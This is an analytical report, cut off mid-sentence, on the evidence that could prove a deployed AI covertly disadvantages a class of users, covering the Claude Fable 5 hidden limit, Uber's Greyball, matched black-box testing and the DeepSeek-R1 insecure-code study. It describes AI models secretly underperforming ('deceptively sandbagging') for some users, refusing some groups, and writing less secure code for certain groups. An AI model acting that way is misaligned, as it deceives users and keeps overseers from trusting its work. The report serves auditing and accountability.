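# What evidence could prove that a deployed AI covertly disadvantages a class of users

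## What has to be proved, and where the evidence lies

AI products rarely treat all users the same. Chatbots adjust their answers to a person's country, language and past conversations, and lenders, shops and employers use AI to set credit terms, prices and shortlists. Much of this is harmless or useful. It is covert differential treatment when a system treats one class of users differently and nobody tells them. A class of users is a group of people or organisations that share a trait the system can detect or infer, such as a language, an employer or a make of phone, whether or not the law protects it.

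Sometimes a company covertly disadvantages a class of users on purpose. In June 2026, Anthropic released its model Claude Fable 5 with a limit on help for building rival frontier models. Willison (2026) pointed out in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* that users would not see this limit. In other cases, the disadvantage results from training or faulty software, and nobody chose it. Either way, the accusation is that the product serves one class of users worse than others. To prove it, an investigator has to break it into five claims and find separate evidence for each.

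### The five claims

Suppose, to take an invented case, that a chatbot which advises people on debt gives weaker advice to users on old phones.

The claim of difference is that the system treats a definable class differently. An investigator has to define "old" before looking at the answers, for example as more than five years since release, because anyone who tries enough cut-offs will find one that produces a gap. A language model's wording varies from one run to the next, so two contrasting screenshots are very weak evidence of a difference.

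Harm has to be proved separately from a difference in answers, since a shorter answer may be clearer. Investigators have to pick a measure that matters to the user, such as how often the chatbot mentions a free repayment plan, and score the answers on it.

Causation is usually harder to prove. Owners of old phones may be poorer or older than other users, write shorter questions and run an outdated version of the app. Any of these could produce the gap, so the investigator has to show that the phone itself causes it.

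The evidence must also show non-disclosure, meaning that nobody told the users. Companies often disclose something, so the dispute is over how much. In September 2025 Nick Turley, head of ChatGPT at OpenAI, said in a statement reproduced by Willison (2025) that ChatGPT may switch to a different model for a single message when a conversation turns sensitive or emotional, and that it names the active model when asked. But a user who has never heard of the switching has little reason to ask.

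The last claim is that someone at the company intended the difference, or knew about it and let it continue. Tests of the product can make this more or less plausible but can seldom settle it.

### The path of one request

A user on an old phone asks a debt-advice chatbot whether to combine two loans. The question passes through several layers of software, possibly run by more than one company, before the user gets an answer.

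A user's message can reach the model with information the user never typed. Willison (2025), in *I really don’t like ChatGPT’s new memory dossier*, got ChatGPT to print hidden text that OpenAI was adding to his new chats. The text included his country, his subscription plan, the age of his account in weeks and the exact model code of his iPhone. A language model can respond to such details even if no one meant it to. Willison had only the model's printout of the text, while OpenAI holds the authoritative record of what it attached.

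The disadvantage could also come from the system prompt, the standing instructions that a company places before the user's message, usually out of the user's sight. One line about keeping answers brief on small screens could make the advice less thorough. In April 2026, Anthropic similarly told the model behind its programming tool, Claude Code, to keep final responses to 100 words unless the task required more. According to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, weeks of internal testing had shown no loss of quality, but a broader set of tests later showed a 3% drop on one evaluation. The company that builds the app, which may be a bank or a start-up that rents its model from another company, holds the prompt and its earlier versions.

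A classifier, a smaller model that sorts requests, may trigger a restriction. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5, which reports the model's tests and safeguards, lists classifiers for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, attempts to copy the model, and frontier AI development. In Anthropic's own apps, a flagged request goes to a weaker model and the user gets a notice. When a flagged request comes from an outside developer's software through the API, the software by default gets a refusal with a reason. The developer then has a record that the software's user may never see.

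Restrictions can also depend on a user's account or employer. After a run of risky-looking requests about hacking or biology from one account, OpenAI may temporarily apply extra checks to every request the account sends to certain models, whatever the topic. It shows a message when a check runs. Under OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks*, an entire organisation can lose access to a model if it has not given each user a separate identifier. Colleagues of one flagged user would then get worse service although they had done nothing to cause it. The organisation receives an error code, while OpenAI holds the record of what triggered the restriction.

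The request now reaches a router, software that decides which model answers. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, its router chose a model based on the conversation's type and complexity, the need for tools and the user's stated wishes, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025). OpenAI kept retraining the router on signals such as how often users switched models. Once users reached their usage limit, smaller models took over. Some of the models were weaker and cheaper than others, as Fortune (2025) noted. A router can disadvantage owners of old phones without any information about their phones. If those owners type short, plain questions, it may send them to the cheaper model more often. The operator's routing log would show this, but users would see it only if the app displayed the model's name.

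Evidence may also lie in the model's weights, the numbers set by training, because they can make a class do worse without any written rule. Anthropic's system card for Fable 5, for instance, states that output quality varies by language. The developer holds the weights and the training data, but anyone with access to the model can measure its behaviour.

An output filter may then withhold the answer. If the filter makes more mistakes on one dialect than on another, speakers of the first will lose more answers. The filter's operator has the log of what it blocked. In a shop's or lender's product, another rule may set the price or rank the offers. The seller holds that rule, which may have no connection to the language model.

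### Four causes that look alike from outside

The simplest explanation for the old-phone gap is that a manager decided that owners of old phones seldom pay for upgrades and deliberately set a rule that sends those users to the cheap model.

The gap could also be a side effect of training. *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users* (Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara, 2024) tested GPT-4, Claude Opus and Llama 3 on multiple-choice questions preceded by short user biographies. On 817 questions about common misconceptions, all three models were significantly less accurate for users described as less educated. Claude Opus refused to answer users described as less educated, non-native English speakers almost 11% of the time, against 3.61% when it saw no biography. The researchers suspect biased training data and human raters who rewarded answers that matched their existing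 beliefs, but they tested neither explanation. They also concede that the biographies they generated rely on stereotypes, which may exaggerate the effect. Newer models have replaced all three, so the percentages are out of date, but the experiment illustrates how a gap can appear without anyone specifying it.

Engineering faults are more erratic. Anthropic traced complaints about Claude Code in March and April 2026 to three separate changes. One was the 100-word instruction. Another lowered the default amount of reasoning, because long reasoning sometimes made the screen seem frozen. The third contained a bug that made the software keep discarding the model's earlier reasoning in any session left idle for over an hour. This gave people who took long breaks a more forgetful assistant, unintentionally making them a disadvantaged class. Each change affected a different portion of traffic on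 a different schedule. Anthropic's staff, with full access to their own systems, at first struggled to tell the complaints from normal variation and took over a week to find the cause of the bug. InfoQ (2025) described a similar episode at Anthropic in August and September 2025, with three overlapping faults, one of which affected 16% of requests to the model Sonnet 4 in its worst hour.

The remaining possibility is that the requests themselves differ in a way that justifies different answers. Someone who asks a harder question may get a slower, stronger model, and someone who asks how to break into a server may get a refusal. Security professionals ask such questions as part of their work, and OpenAI has acknowledged that its safeguards may affect them while it calibrates its classifiers. People can disagree about which requests justify different treatment. A restriction on dangerous requests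 may be legitimate even if its false alarms fall mainly on one profession.

Some clues help separate these causes. A fault tends to appear with one software release and disappear with another. An effect of training should turn up wherever the same model runs, including outside the app. If the gap vanishes when users of old and new phones send identical questions, differences in what they usually ask probably explain it. A deliberate rule should leave a trace in code or settings, although the trace may not show why anyone wrote it. A bug also becomes a decision if managers discover it and choose to leave it in place.

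### What the law covers

US discrimination law distinguishes two kinds of wrong. Disparate treatment means treating people differently because of a protected trait such as race or sex, and it requires proof of intent. Disparate impact, which can be shown without that proof, means that a neutral practice harms a protected group disproportionately. In credit, according to Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B*, a lender could traditionally defend a practice with a disparate impact by showing a legitimate business need that the lender could not reasonably meet in a less harmful way. Where the law protects age, a company that routes requests from old phones to a weaker model to shed elderly customers commits disparate treatment. If the company does this to save money, and elderly customers happen to own most of the old phones, only a disparate-impact claim fits.

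Two federal agencies have curtailed disparate-impact claims. In April 2026 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which regulates consumer lending, finalised a rule under which the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, the main credit discrimination law, no longer supports them. Bloomberg Government's *US Fair Lending Enforcement Curbed Under Trump CFPB’s Final Rule* (2026) described this as the loss of a tool against unintended bias. The Justice Department has dropped disparate-impact liability under Title VI, which governs recipients of federal money, according to Cooley's *DOJ Ends Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VI, Narrowing Civil Rights Enforcement*. Disparate-impact claims about jobs and housing are more secure because the Supreme Court has recognised them, which the CFPB acknowledged, according to Mondaq's summary.

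The law is not settled. Two civil rights and community groups sued over the CFPB rule in October 2026 (Rouzer, 2026, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*). New Jersey has adopted its own disparate-impact rule, which mortgage lenders have asked a federal court to strike down (Romero, 2026, *Mortgage Bankers Association sues to block New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule*). The same lending chatbot may therefore be lawful in one state but unlawful in another.

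Many classes fall outside discrimination law. US credit law protects race, colour, religion, national origin, sex, marital status, age, receipt of public assistance, and the use of one's rights under consumer credit law, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig. It does not list competitors, the wealthy, critics of a government or owners of old phones. Some places protect more traits (Washington, D.C. includes political affiliation), but Europe has similar gaps. *The Theory of Artificial Immutability* (Wachter, 2022) found that groups companies already use for advertising and pricing, such as dog owners, video gamers and the poor, have no protection in North American or European discrimination law unless someone can map them onto a protected group, which is rare in practice. AI also creates groups from data such as mouse movements. Some of these have no description a human would understand,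 so their members would struggle to say what they have in common.

These people may still have a case in consumer or contract law. US consumer law forbids companies to mislead customers, including by omission, about things that matter to their choices, and the Federal Trade Commission does not have to prove intent to deceive. EU law on unfair commercial practices has similar rules. Both can also cover dark patterns, which are interface designs that steer people into choices they would not otherwise make, such as an app that hides the switch to its better model while urging users to buy a new phone. A business customer may have to rely on its contract, so the wording matters. For example, Anthropic's terms forbid using Claude to develop competing models, so a rival would have a weak complaint about poor help with that task, but a stronger one if Claude secretly did its bookkeeping badly.

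### How sure a court has to be

Most civil cases in the US require proof by a preponderance of the evidence, which HR Dive describes as more likely than not. The U.S. Supreme Court confirmed this default in *E.M.D. Sales, Inc. v. Carrera* (2025), a dispute over overtime pay. Courts require more when a statute or the Constitution does, and in rare cases where the government takes drastic action against a person, such as removing citizenship. The workers wanted their employer to meet a higher standard, partly because employers control much of the evidence. The Court refused because employers also control much of the evidence in discrimination suits, where the ordinary standard applies. An AI company's control of its logs probably wouldn't change the standard for people who sue it either.

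Scientists use a different convention. They usually call a gap statistically significant if one at least that large would appear less than 5% of the time when no real difference exists. This does not give the probability that the accusation is true. Suppose a team tests 200 traits, of which 10 really affect a chatbot's answers. If its test catches 80% of real effects, it finds 8 of them. It also raises a false alarm on 5% of the other 190, or 9.5 on average. Only about 46% of its significant findings are then real, so one such finding with no other evidence would fail the civil standard.

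A gap that narrowly misses statistical significance may still persuade a court if the company's own code contains a rule that would produce it. With millions of chats to compare, a difference too small for any user to notice will pass a significance test but do nothing to establish harm.

### The old-phone case

Suppose a consumer group collects 2,000 answers that the debt chatbot gave real users, half on old phones and half on new ones. Graders who cannot see the phone model find that 31% of the answers on old phones leave out the free repayment plan, against 19% on new ones. The group has shown a difference, because chance would almost never produce a gap that wide, and it has shown harm, because the omission costs people money.

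The group has not yet shown that the phone model causes the gap. Old phones cannot install the latest version of the app, and the earlier version cuts off long answers. So the group installs the same version on both kinds of phone and sends identical questions from each. The gap shrinks from 12 percentage points to 7. The phone model accounts for those 7 points, and the app version or differences in users' questions account for the other 5.

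On disclosure, the company points to a help page with the words "answers may vary by device", which its lawyers call notice. The group replies that nobody would learn from those words that the advice was worse. A court could accept either argument.

The evidence of intent looks even weaker. The code history shows that an engineer sent old phones to a smaller model because long answers froze their screens. A claim of disparate treatment fails on that record. A disparate-impact claim would need proof that elderly people own more of the old phones, and a law that allows the claim. A consumer-law claim might still succeed if the company had advertised the same expert advice for everyone. If an analyst reported the gap to her manager in March, and the manager closed the ticket without acting, the group could argue that the company knew from March onwards, but would first have to obtain the ticket.

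## Cases revealed by company disclosures and insiders

The consumer group in the old-phone case could measure the gap from outside, but it needed the company's records to learn why it existed. Occasionally a company publishes this kind of information, or an employee passes it to a reporter. For example, Anthropic itself disclosed the hidden limit on Claude Fable 5.

### The hidden limit in Claude Fable 5

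Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 with a 319-page system card. *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* (2026), an essay posted the next day, reproduces the card's original Section 1.5. Anthropic announced in that section that it would limit the model's effectiveness on requests for "frontier LLM development", or building the most advanced language models. Its examples were pipelines for pretraining (the first main stage of training), infrastructure for training one model on many computers, and AI chip design. Users could see when requests about hacking or dangerous biology went to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. Requests about frontier development stayed with Fable, which would give less effective help without telling the user.

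Anthropic gave three examples of ways to do this but did not specify which it was using. Prompt modification changes the text that reaches the model, for instance by adding an instruction the user never sees. A steering vector is a list of numbers that software adds to the model's internal calculations to push its output in a chosen direction. Parameter-efficient fine-tuning trains a small set of weights, which the operator can switch on for some requests while leaving the main model unchanged.

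The company estimated that the limit would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations. If each of those organisations sent an average amount of traffic, roughly 30% of their requests would have triggered the limit. The share would be lower if they used Claude more than the average customer, as AI developers probably would.

Anthropic left all of this out of its launch post, where it listed only its classifiers for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and attempts to copy the model. It promised to inform users whenever Opus took over. It also said that more than 95% of sessions involved no such switch, and that in those sessions Fable performed effectively as well as Mythos 5, the less restricted version reserved for selected partners. But the hidden limit did not cause a switch, so the 95% would have included sessions that the limit weakened. Unless Mythos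 5 had the same limit, the comparison was wrong for those sessions, and a false statement is usually easier to challenge in court than an omission.

Willison, who copied the passage on 10 June, credits Jonathon Ready with drawing attention to it. Criticism had begun within hours of the release. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reports that it came from safety experts who usually side with Anthropic as well as from the company's regular critics. By the end of that day, Anthropic had told reporters that it would make the limit visible and apologised for making "the wrong tradeoff". Flagged requests would now go to Opus 4.8 with a notice, as requests about hacking did. The restriction itself stayed, and Willison (2026) expressed disappointment about this in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*.

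### Anthropic's reasons and the objections

Anthropic defended the restriction on safety grounds, because it feared that Fable would help other developers build equally risky systems without equally good safeguards. The ban on competing models in its terms of service restrains only people who intend to follow it. After the backlash, the company also cited national security. *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) quotes a spokesperson who feared that foreign adversaries would use Claude to optimise their chips. The original passage doesn't mention adversaries, so this reason is weaker evidence of why the company made the rule.

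*Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, by Zvi Mowshowitz, reproduces the company's fuller explanation for keeping the safeguard secret. According to the company, people can probe a visible safeguard by rewording a forbidden request until the notice stops appearing, so the safeguard has to catch a wide range of similar requests, many of them harmless. A hidden safeguard can be narrower, because someone who gets a mediocre answer cannot tell whether the safeguard or the difficulty of the question caused it. The same is true of automated attacks, which send many variants of a request and use each result to choose the next.

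If silent safeguards work so well, it is odd that Anthropic did not use them against hackers, and *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* admits that it cannot explain why. Anthropic's explanation suggests that time was a factor, because a visible safeguard takes longer to make robust and the company wanted to release the model quickly.

Mowshowitz accepts the logic of hiding the limit but still thinks it was a serious mistake. If users suspect sabotage whenever an answer about machine learning looks odd, a limit that affects 0.03% of requests might cast doubt on 3% of them. He would prefer a visible limit that triggers ten times as often. His numbers are illustrative, and nobody measured this loss of trust, but there is a little anecdotal evidence of it. *Thoughts on Claude Fable’s silent safeguards* describes its writer's conversations with many friends in safety research during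 the first day. Almost none could tell whether their work would trigger the limit, and they were very hesitant to use Fable as a result.

Secrecy also makes mistakes harder to correct. When a visible classifier flags harmless work, users complain and help the developer improve the classifier, but users cannot complain about a flag they cannot see. A company could also widen the rule later, and customers who noticed worse answers might attribute them to ordinary variation.

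Some critics pointed to Anthropic's commercial interest. Jeremy Howard, who heads the research group Fast.ai, objected that Anthropic was using its best model for its own frontier research while sabotaging anyone else who tried to do the same. Nathan Lambert, a researcher who works on open models, asked in Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* why Anthropic had not used a visible classifier, as it did for biology. He saw the exception as an attempt to entrench Anthropic's market position. He later praised the reversal but wrote that it did not fully restore trust.

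Either a safety motive or a commercial motive could have produced this rule, but its exceptions might distinguish the two. A company worried only about careless developers would have reason to exempt a rival with strong safeguards, whereas a company protecting its lead would restrict that rival above all. Anthropic mentions no exemptions in the passage, although they would have been hard to administer.

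### What Anthropic's admission proves

Anthropic had put its intent in writing, so a court could find from the original passage that Anthropic had a policy of giving less effective help with certain work, that it chose the work, and that it meant to keep individual users from noticing. The disadvantaged class was people and organisations developing frontier models, whom the system recognised by their requests.

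Section 7.6 of the revised system card, which covers the model's possible welfare, contains more evidence. In it, Anthropic confirms that the first safeguards involved "runtime modification of Claude's capabilities", meaning it altered the model's abilities while the model was in use. Early prototypes caused repeated reasoning failures, and the company monitored later versions for signs of distress. It also gave Claude models internal documentation on the safeguards and interviewed them about it. These details rule out an accident, and a litigant would know to ask for the documentation and the prototypes' test results. The section's heading uses the term "competitive use safeguards", which critics could cite as a sign of a commercial motive, although it may only repeat wording from the terms of service.

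The admission does not identify anyone who received a weakened answer. A customer who suspected the limit could not confirm it, and an outsider would have struggled to detect a rule that affected so few requests. According to Mowshowitz, many people on Twitter insisted that the true rate must be far above 0.03%, but only Anthropic had the records to check. The figure was also a forecast made at launch, and the limit's classifier may have flagged more requests than planned or missed some of its targets.

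The passage also did not include any measure of how much worse the answers became. In a comment on *Thoughts on Claude Fable’s silent safeguards*, one reader described checking possibly incorrect mathematics in a machine-learning paper when a notice announced the switch to Opus 4.8. The work was so good that the reader would not have noticed the switch otherwise. This single anecdote is about the visible version of the limit, so it cannot show how much the hidden version affected answers, but it suggests that some users may have lost very little. A rival seeking damages would need to show a concrete loss, such as a training run that failed because of Fable's bad code, and date it to the few days when the hidden limit was active. The end of that period is unclear, because Anthropic promised only that the change would start that week.

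Anyone citing this evidence has to rely on copies, because on 11 June Anthropic rewrote Section 1.5 to describe the visible version and removed the three methods and the traffic estimate. The card's cover is still dated 9 June. A changelog mentions the earlier version and lists the sections that changed, but doesn't include the old wording. Willison, Lambert and the essayist had all posted long excerpts, and the wording matches where they overlap. News reports are less reliable. Quiroz-Gutierrez wrote on 11 June that Fable had been silently handing the affected requests to a less capable model, which Anthropic had expressly ruled out in the original text.

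Another company might publish nothing. Forethought's *Notes on Inference Integrity* warns that a developer could use similar techniques against a political party or a single person, then quickly withdraw them. Such a rule would be far easier to hide than a change in the goals of training. Forethought also argues that Fable's limit plausibly conflicted with Claude's Constitution, Anthropic's document on how the model should behave. Under the Constitution, Claude should make clear where it is not helping fully, rather than "deceptively sandbagging" (secretly underperforming). Forethought wants companies to pledge not to use undisclosed interventions of this kind, so that employees who find one have a clear reason to report it.

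### Uber's Greyball

Employees exposed an earlier case, in which the ride-hailing company Uber covertly treated some users differently. In March 2017 the New York Times reported, based on documents and interviews with four current and former employees, that Uber used a tool called Greyball to evade officials. Uber sometimes began operating in a city without permission, and inspectors would hail cars to catch its drivers. Staff therefore looked for signs that a user was an inspector, such as opening the app repeatedly near government offices, paying with a card from a police credit union, or using the kind of cheap phone that officials bought for these operations. Once staff had tagged a user's account, the app could show that user imaginary cars or no cars.

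A video from late 2014 shows Erich England, a code enforcement inspector in Portland, Oregon, trying and failing to get an Uber ride. Rides are cancelled for many innocent reasons, and the real reason became known only through the leak more than two years later. The city also learned from the leak what to ask for. Portland's transportation bureau investigated and found that Uber had tagged 17 accounts, 16 of them belonging to government officials, and had denied 29 ride requests from the bureau's officers over two weeks in December 2014. Anthropic's disclosure did not include comparable counts.

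Uber's defence resembled Anthropic's. Greyball was part of a programme named after violations of Uber's terms of service, and the company said it targeted people who broke those terms, including competitors and opponents who helped officials with secret stings. Within days of the report, Uber banned the use of Greyball against local regulators. A breach of the terms might justify refusing someone a ride, but Uber showed inspectors imaginary cars so that they wouldn't realise they had been identified and try again with a new account. Anthropic likewise wanted to stop people from learning what triggered its safeguard.

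Greyball applied to particular people, whereas Anthropic's limit applied to a kind of request. A tagged inspector could not get a ride even to the airport on a day off, but an engineer at a rival laboratory could still get Fable's full help with a spreadsheet. Evidence that a company singled out named people is harder to explain away as a judgement about risky requests.

### Admissions and leaks in court

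US federal courts generally exclude hearsay, which is a statement made outside court and offered as proof of what it asserts. The rule does not exclude a company's own statements when they are offered against it. A plaintiff could therefore use the original Section 1.5 against Anthropic after showing that the copy was genuine, and the changelog would help show that.

The reversal would be less useful as evidence, because federal courts do not let a plaintiff use a later improvement to prove that the defendant was at fault. Otherwise, companies might hesitate to fix problems. Lawyers could argue over whether the apology was part of the improvement, but Anthropic apologised for striking the wrong balance and did not concede that it had broken the law or harmed anyone.

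How much a leak proves depends largely on who wrote the material and when. A message an engineer wrote about her own work while employed by the company normally counts as the company's statement, but a former employee's newspaper interview does not, so a court would want that person to testify. Leakers also choose what to pass on, and a leaked plan may describe a feature that was never switched on. Portland could check the Greyball story against its own officers' failed attempts to get rides. Without such a comparison, a leak may be more useful for showing investigators which records to demand than for proving what happened to users.

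### Protection for employees who report

The Uber employees stayed anonymous, partly because they feared retaliation. Staff at AI companies now have more legal protection, but California's newest law mainly concerns catastrophes.

That law, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect in January 2026. It bars developers of the most advanced models from punishing employees who report certain dangers to the state attorney general, a federal authority or a manager. It protects only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. They must have reasonable cause to believe that the developer has broken the Act or that its work poses a specific and substantial danger through a catastrophic risk. Such a risk involves the death of, or serious injury to, more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident.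 Secretly giving one class of users worse answers would almost never qualify.

An employee might also rely on the Act's requirement that developers publish any general restrictions on the use of a new model. It is doubtful that a hidden limit counts as one, because the requirement seems to concern what users may do with a model, not how well it works for them.

Section 1102.5 of California's Labor Code is older and more useful here. It protects employees in any industry who report a suspected breach of the law to a government agency or a manager. They need reasonable cause but do not have to be right. The section would cover a report that a lending chatbot illegally discriminates by race, or that a company's advertising misleads customers. It does not cover treatment that is unfair but lawful. It also generally doesn't cover disclosures to the press, so it would have given little protection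 to the people who talked to the Times about Greyball.

The EU's Whistleblower Directive of 2019 is broader. It protects contractors, job applicants and former staff as well as employees, and it covers breaches of consumer, data protection and competition law. Since August 2026 it has also covered breaches of the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI. Someone could therefore report an app that misleads consumers about the quality of its advice without showing a threat to life. However, the directive's list of laws omits the EU's main equality directives, so a report of racial bias may be protected only if it also involves a breach of consumer or data protection law, or if a broader national law covers it.

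California's AI law would not protect the analyst who reported the old-phone gap to her manager, because a company that only rents a model for its debt chatbot is not a frontier developer. Section 1102.5 would protect her for that report if she reasonably believed that the company was advertising falsely, but it probably would not protect her for then sending the ticket to a newspaper. In an EU country, she could report a suspected breach of consumer law directly to the competent authority. If the authority took no appropriate action within three months, or six in some cases, she could go public and remain protected.

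## Controlled tests that change only who the user is

An investigator with no leaked documents can still run a matched test by sending an AI two requests that are identical except for one trait of the supposed user, then comparing the answers. Economists have long studied hiring this way, by sending employers CVs that differ only in the applicant's name. The method suits language models because a tester can cheaply ask one the same question thousands of times, each time in a blank conversation.

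A matched test is a form of black-box testing, in which the tester sees only the inputs and outputs. Every supposed user asks the same questions, so the test bears directly on whether a user's traits cause differences in the answers. Whether the result is convincing depends on details that headlines tend to omit, such as what the tester compared the answers with and how many traits they tried.

### How a matched test works

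The tester picks tasks whose answers can be scored, keeps their wording the same, and adds a statement about the user. *CompAIssionate Other* (2026), a study of how language models respond to people in distress, added a sentence of the form "I'm [identity]" before each person's post and changed nothing else. Each post appeared in 16 versions, including one without the added sentence.

Any change of wording can alter a model's answer, so a test that adds "I'm Muslim" to a prompt needs neutral controls, which add words that should not matter, as well as a version with no added sentence. *The Language of Security* (2026) removed one phrase at a time from programming requests and found that this affected how often open models wrote insecure code. *CompAIssionate Other* used "student" and "teacher" as neutral controls. If "I'm a teacher" changes the answers as much as "I'm Muslim" does, the model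 is probably reacting to personal information in general.

A mirror control replaces the trait with its counterpart, such as Christian for Muslim or straight for gay. If both versions change the answers equally, the model is responding to the subject of religion or sexuality, and neither group is worse off than the other.

The tester then sends each version several times, because a model's answers vary from run to run. Someone who doesn't know which version produced each answer grades them. With thousands of answers, the grader is usually another AI. Blinding it is difficult if the answers repeat the user's identity, so the tester may have to remove names. The grader's overall error rate can also be misleading. In *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (2026), two AI judges rated the political lean of chatbots' replies to users who had stated their views on abortion. The judges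 differed by more than one point on only 5.8% of all replies, but on 28 of the 50 replies that DeepSeek gave to a strongly conservative user's summary of their position. Grading was least reliable where the replies took a side, which is where a biased model would show its bias.

Analysts who ignore this kind of noise become overconfident. Standard errors measure how far chance is likely to move an estimate. In the safety and ideology examples in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026), standard errors were 53–70% too small when analysts ignored variation between AI judges and between prompt wordings.

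Finally, the tester has to correct for the number of comparisons, since each one is another chance of a false alarm. The simplest method, the Bonferroni correction, divides the usual 5% threshold by that number. The Benjamini-Hochberg method is more lenient and limits the expected share of false alarms among the findings. Chandrahas (2026) stresses in *evalci*, a software package for such calculations, that the correction must cover every comparison the tester made, including unreported ones. He reanalysed a ranking of nine language models and found that three of the eight gaps between neighbours were no longer statistically significant after he corrected for all 36 possible pairs.

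### CrowdStrike's test of DeepSeek-R1

In a widely reported test, the American security company CrowdStrike examined whether the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 writes less secure code when a prompt mentions groups or places that are politically sensitive in China (*Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers*, 2025).

The researchers wrote 50 programming tasks in ten areas of security, such as databases and cryptography. They told the model in its system prompt that it was a helpful assistant that generates code, and added a trigger naming a kind of organisation, a place or group, or both, such as "for a cybersecurity company based in Taiwan". They ran every task five times in each of 121 configurations, producing 30,250 responses per model. An AI grader scored the code from 1 (exceptionally secure) to 5 (critically vulnerable).

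When the prompt had no trigger, 19% of DeepSeek-R1's responses contained vulnerable code. When the code was for an industrial control system in Tibet, 27.2% did. The increase is 8.2 percentage points, or 43% of the baseline, though CrowdStrike described it as almost 50%. The company also reported significantly less secure code when prompts mentioned Uyghurs or Falun Gong, a spiritual movement that China bans, but did not publish those rates.

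DeepSeek-R1 also refused to write code for Falun Gong in 45% of cases, while Western models almost always complied. Sometimes it wrote a detailed plan in its visible reasoning and then refused in one line. Chance cannot plausibly explain a gap that large. But users can see a refusal and take the work elsewhere, so the case for covert disadvantage depends on the insecure code.

CrowdStrike checked its AI grader against one human annotator on 85 responses and found it 91% accurate at identifying vulnerable code. With a sample that small, the true accuracy could be anywhere from about 82% to 95%. Mistakes unrelated to the trigger would tend to shrink a real gap, not create one. But a grader that could see the trigger might be harsher on some groups, and code can reveal its intended user. For example, in a follow-up experiment, DeepSeek-R1 built a web app called "Uyghurs Unchained". CrowdStrike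 does not mention hiding such names from the grader.

The follow-up was striking but less rigorous. The researchers asked for a complete website with user accounts and an administrator's panel, in a prompt containing many triggers. DeepSeek-R1 produced a working site but left out any real login check, so anyone could open the panel and see users' data. The site had severe flaws every time the researchers repeated the test, while the neutral control, a football fan club's website, had milder ones. The company did not publish scores for the two sites, so readers cannot calculate how much of the difference chance might explain.

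### Could the Tibet result be chance?

The main experiment did produce numbers that outsiders can check. Each configuration had 250 responses (50 tasks, five runs each). Suppose that the 19% baseline also comes from 250 responses. Across both groups, 23.1% of the code was vulnerable. If the trigger had no effect, the standard error of the difference would be

√(0.231 × 0.769 × 2/250) ≈ 0.038, or 3.8 percentage points.

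The observed gap of 8.2 points is about 2.2 times its standard error. Chance alone would produce a gap at least that wide, in either direction, about 3% of the time (p = 0.03). The result would pass the usual 5% test if the researchers had tried only this trigger.

However, CrowdStrike compared 120 triggers with the baseline, so it should have expected about six false alarms at the 5% level even if no trigger mattered. The Bonferroni correction lowers the threshold to 0.05/120, or about 0.0004, and the Tibet result misses it by a wide margin. Under the Benjamini-Hochberg correction, the result would remain significant only if more than 70 of the 120 triggers produced results about as strong. CrowdStrike reported "several" significant triggers without naming its statistical test or mentioning a correction. Uren (2025), in *DeepSeek and Musk's Grok Both Toe the Party Line*, suspected that the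 company had picked its most egregious results, since it gave a rate for one very specific scenario and none for Taiwan, Hong Kong or Tibet in general.

The choice of control also matters. Tom's Hardware's *China foes get worse results using DeepSeek, research suggests* repeats figures the Washington Post published in September 2025 from the same research. When a prompt asked for an industrial control system without naming a group or region, 22.8% of the code had flaws. If the two reports used the same scoring, the industrial control system accounted for nearly half of the 8.2-point gap, and mentioning Tibet added only 4.4 points. With 250 responses per group, a difference that small could easily be chance (p ≈ 0.26).

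The gap was much larger when the prompt assigned the control system to the Islamic State. The rate of flawed code rose to 42.1%, and the difference passes even the Bonferroni threshold. It still passes when the 61% of Islamic State requests that the model refused are excluded, which leaves only about 98 responses. But governments around the world treat the Islamic State as a terrorist group. The best-supported result in the published figures therefore suggests that the model writes worse code for a group widely condemned in its training text, and provides little evidence about whether it is especially hostile to China's critics.

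### Why five runs are not five tasks

These calculations assume that the responses are independent, meaning that knowing one doesn't help predict the next. Repeated runs of the same task violate this assumption. If a task is easy to do securely, all five answers to it will probably be secure, so the fifth adds little information.

In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) found that the correct standard error was three times the naive one on a reading test whose questions came in related groups. By his formula, if question difficulty is spread evenly from impossible to trivial, answering each question five times gives about as much information as answering 2.1 times as many questions once each. If CrowdStrike's prompts vary in the same way, its 250 responses carry as much information as about 107 independent ones, and the p-value for Tibet against the 19% baseline rises from 0.03 to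 about 0.15.

Accounting for the matched design would tend to lower the p-value instead. Both groups contain the same 50 tasks, so an analyst can calculate the gap for each task separately, which cancels out differences in difficulty. Miller recommends this wherever possible because it usually gives a more precise estimate. It requires results for each task, which CrowdStrike did not include in its post, so outsiders cannot tell whether the proper p-value is above or below 0.03.

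### The failed replication

*Unsuccessful attempt at getting DeepSeek-R1 to generate more vulnerable code*, an online post by researchers in the AI safety training programme MATS, describes several attempts to reproduce the effect. The researchers ran 20 tasks five times each with two of the prominent triggers and a control, and had an AI grade the code from 1 to 5. They saw no noticeable difference, even when they replaced the scale with yes-or-no questions about particular flaws.

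They also used 282 samples from CyberSecEval 4, a set of security tests by Meta and CrowdStrike. This time they scored the code by static analysis, in which software searches code for known flaws without running it. Again they found no noticeable difference. Ordinary programming ability did not decline either, even when they made the prompts much more hostile to the Chinese Communist Party.

These failures are weaker evidence than they look. A test's power is its chance of detecting an effect that really exists. To detect a rise from p₁ to p₂ with 80% power at the 5% level, each group needs about

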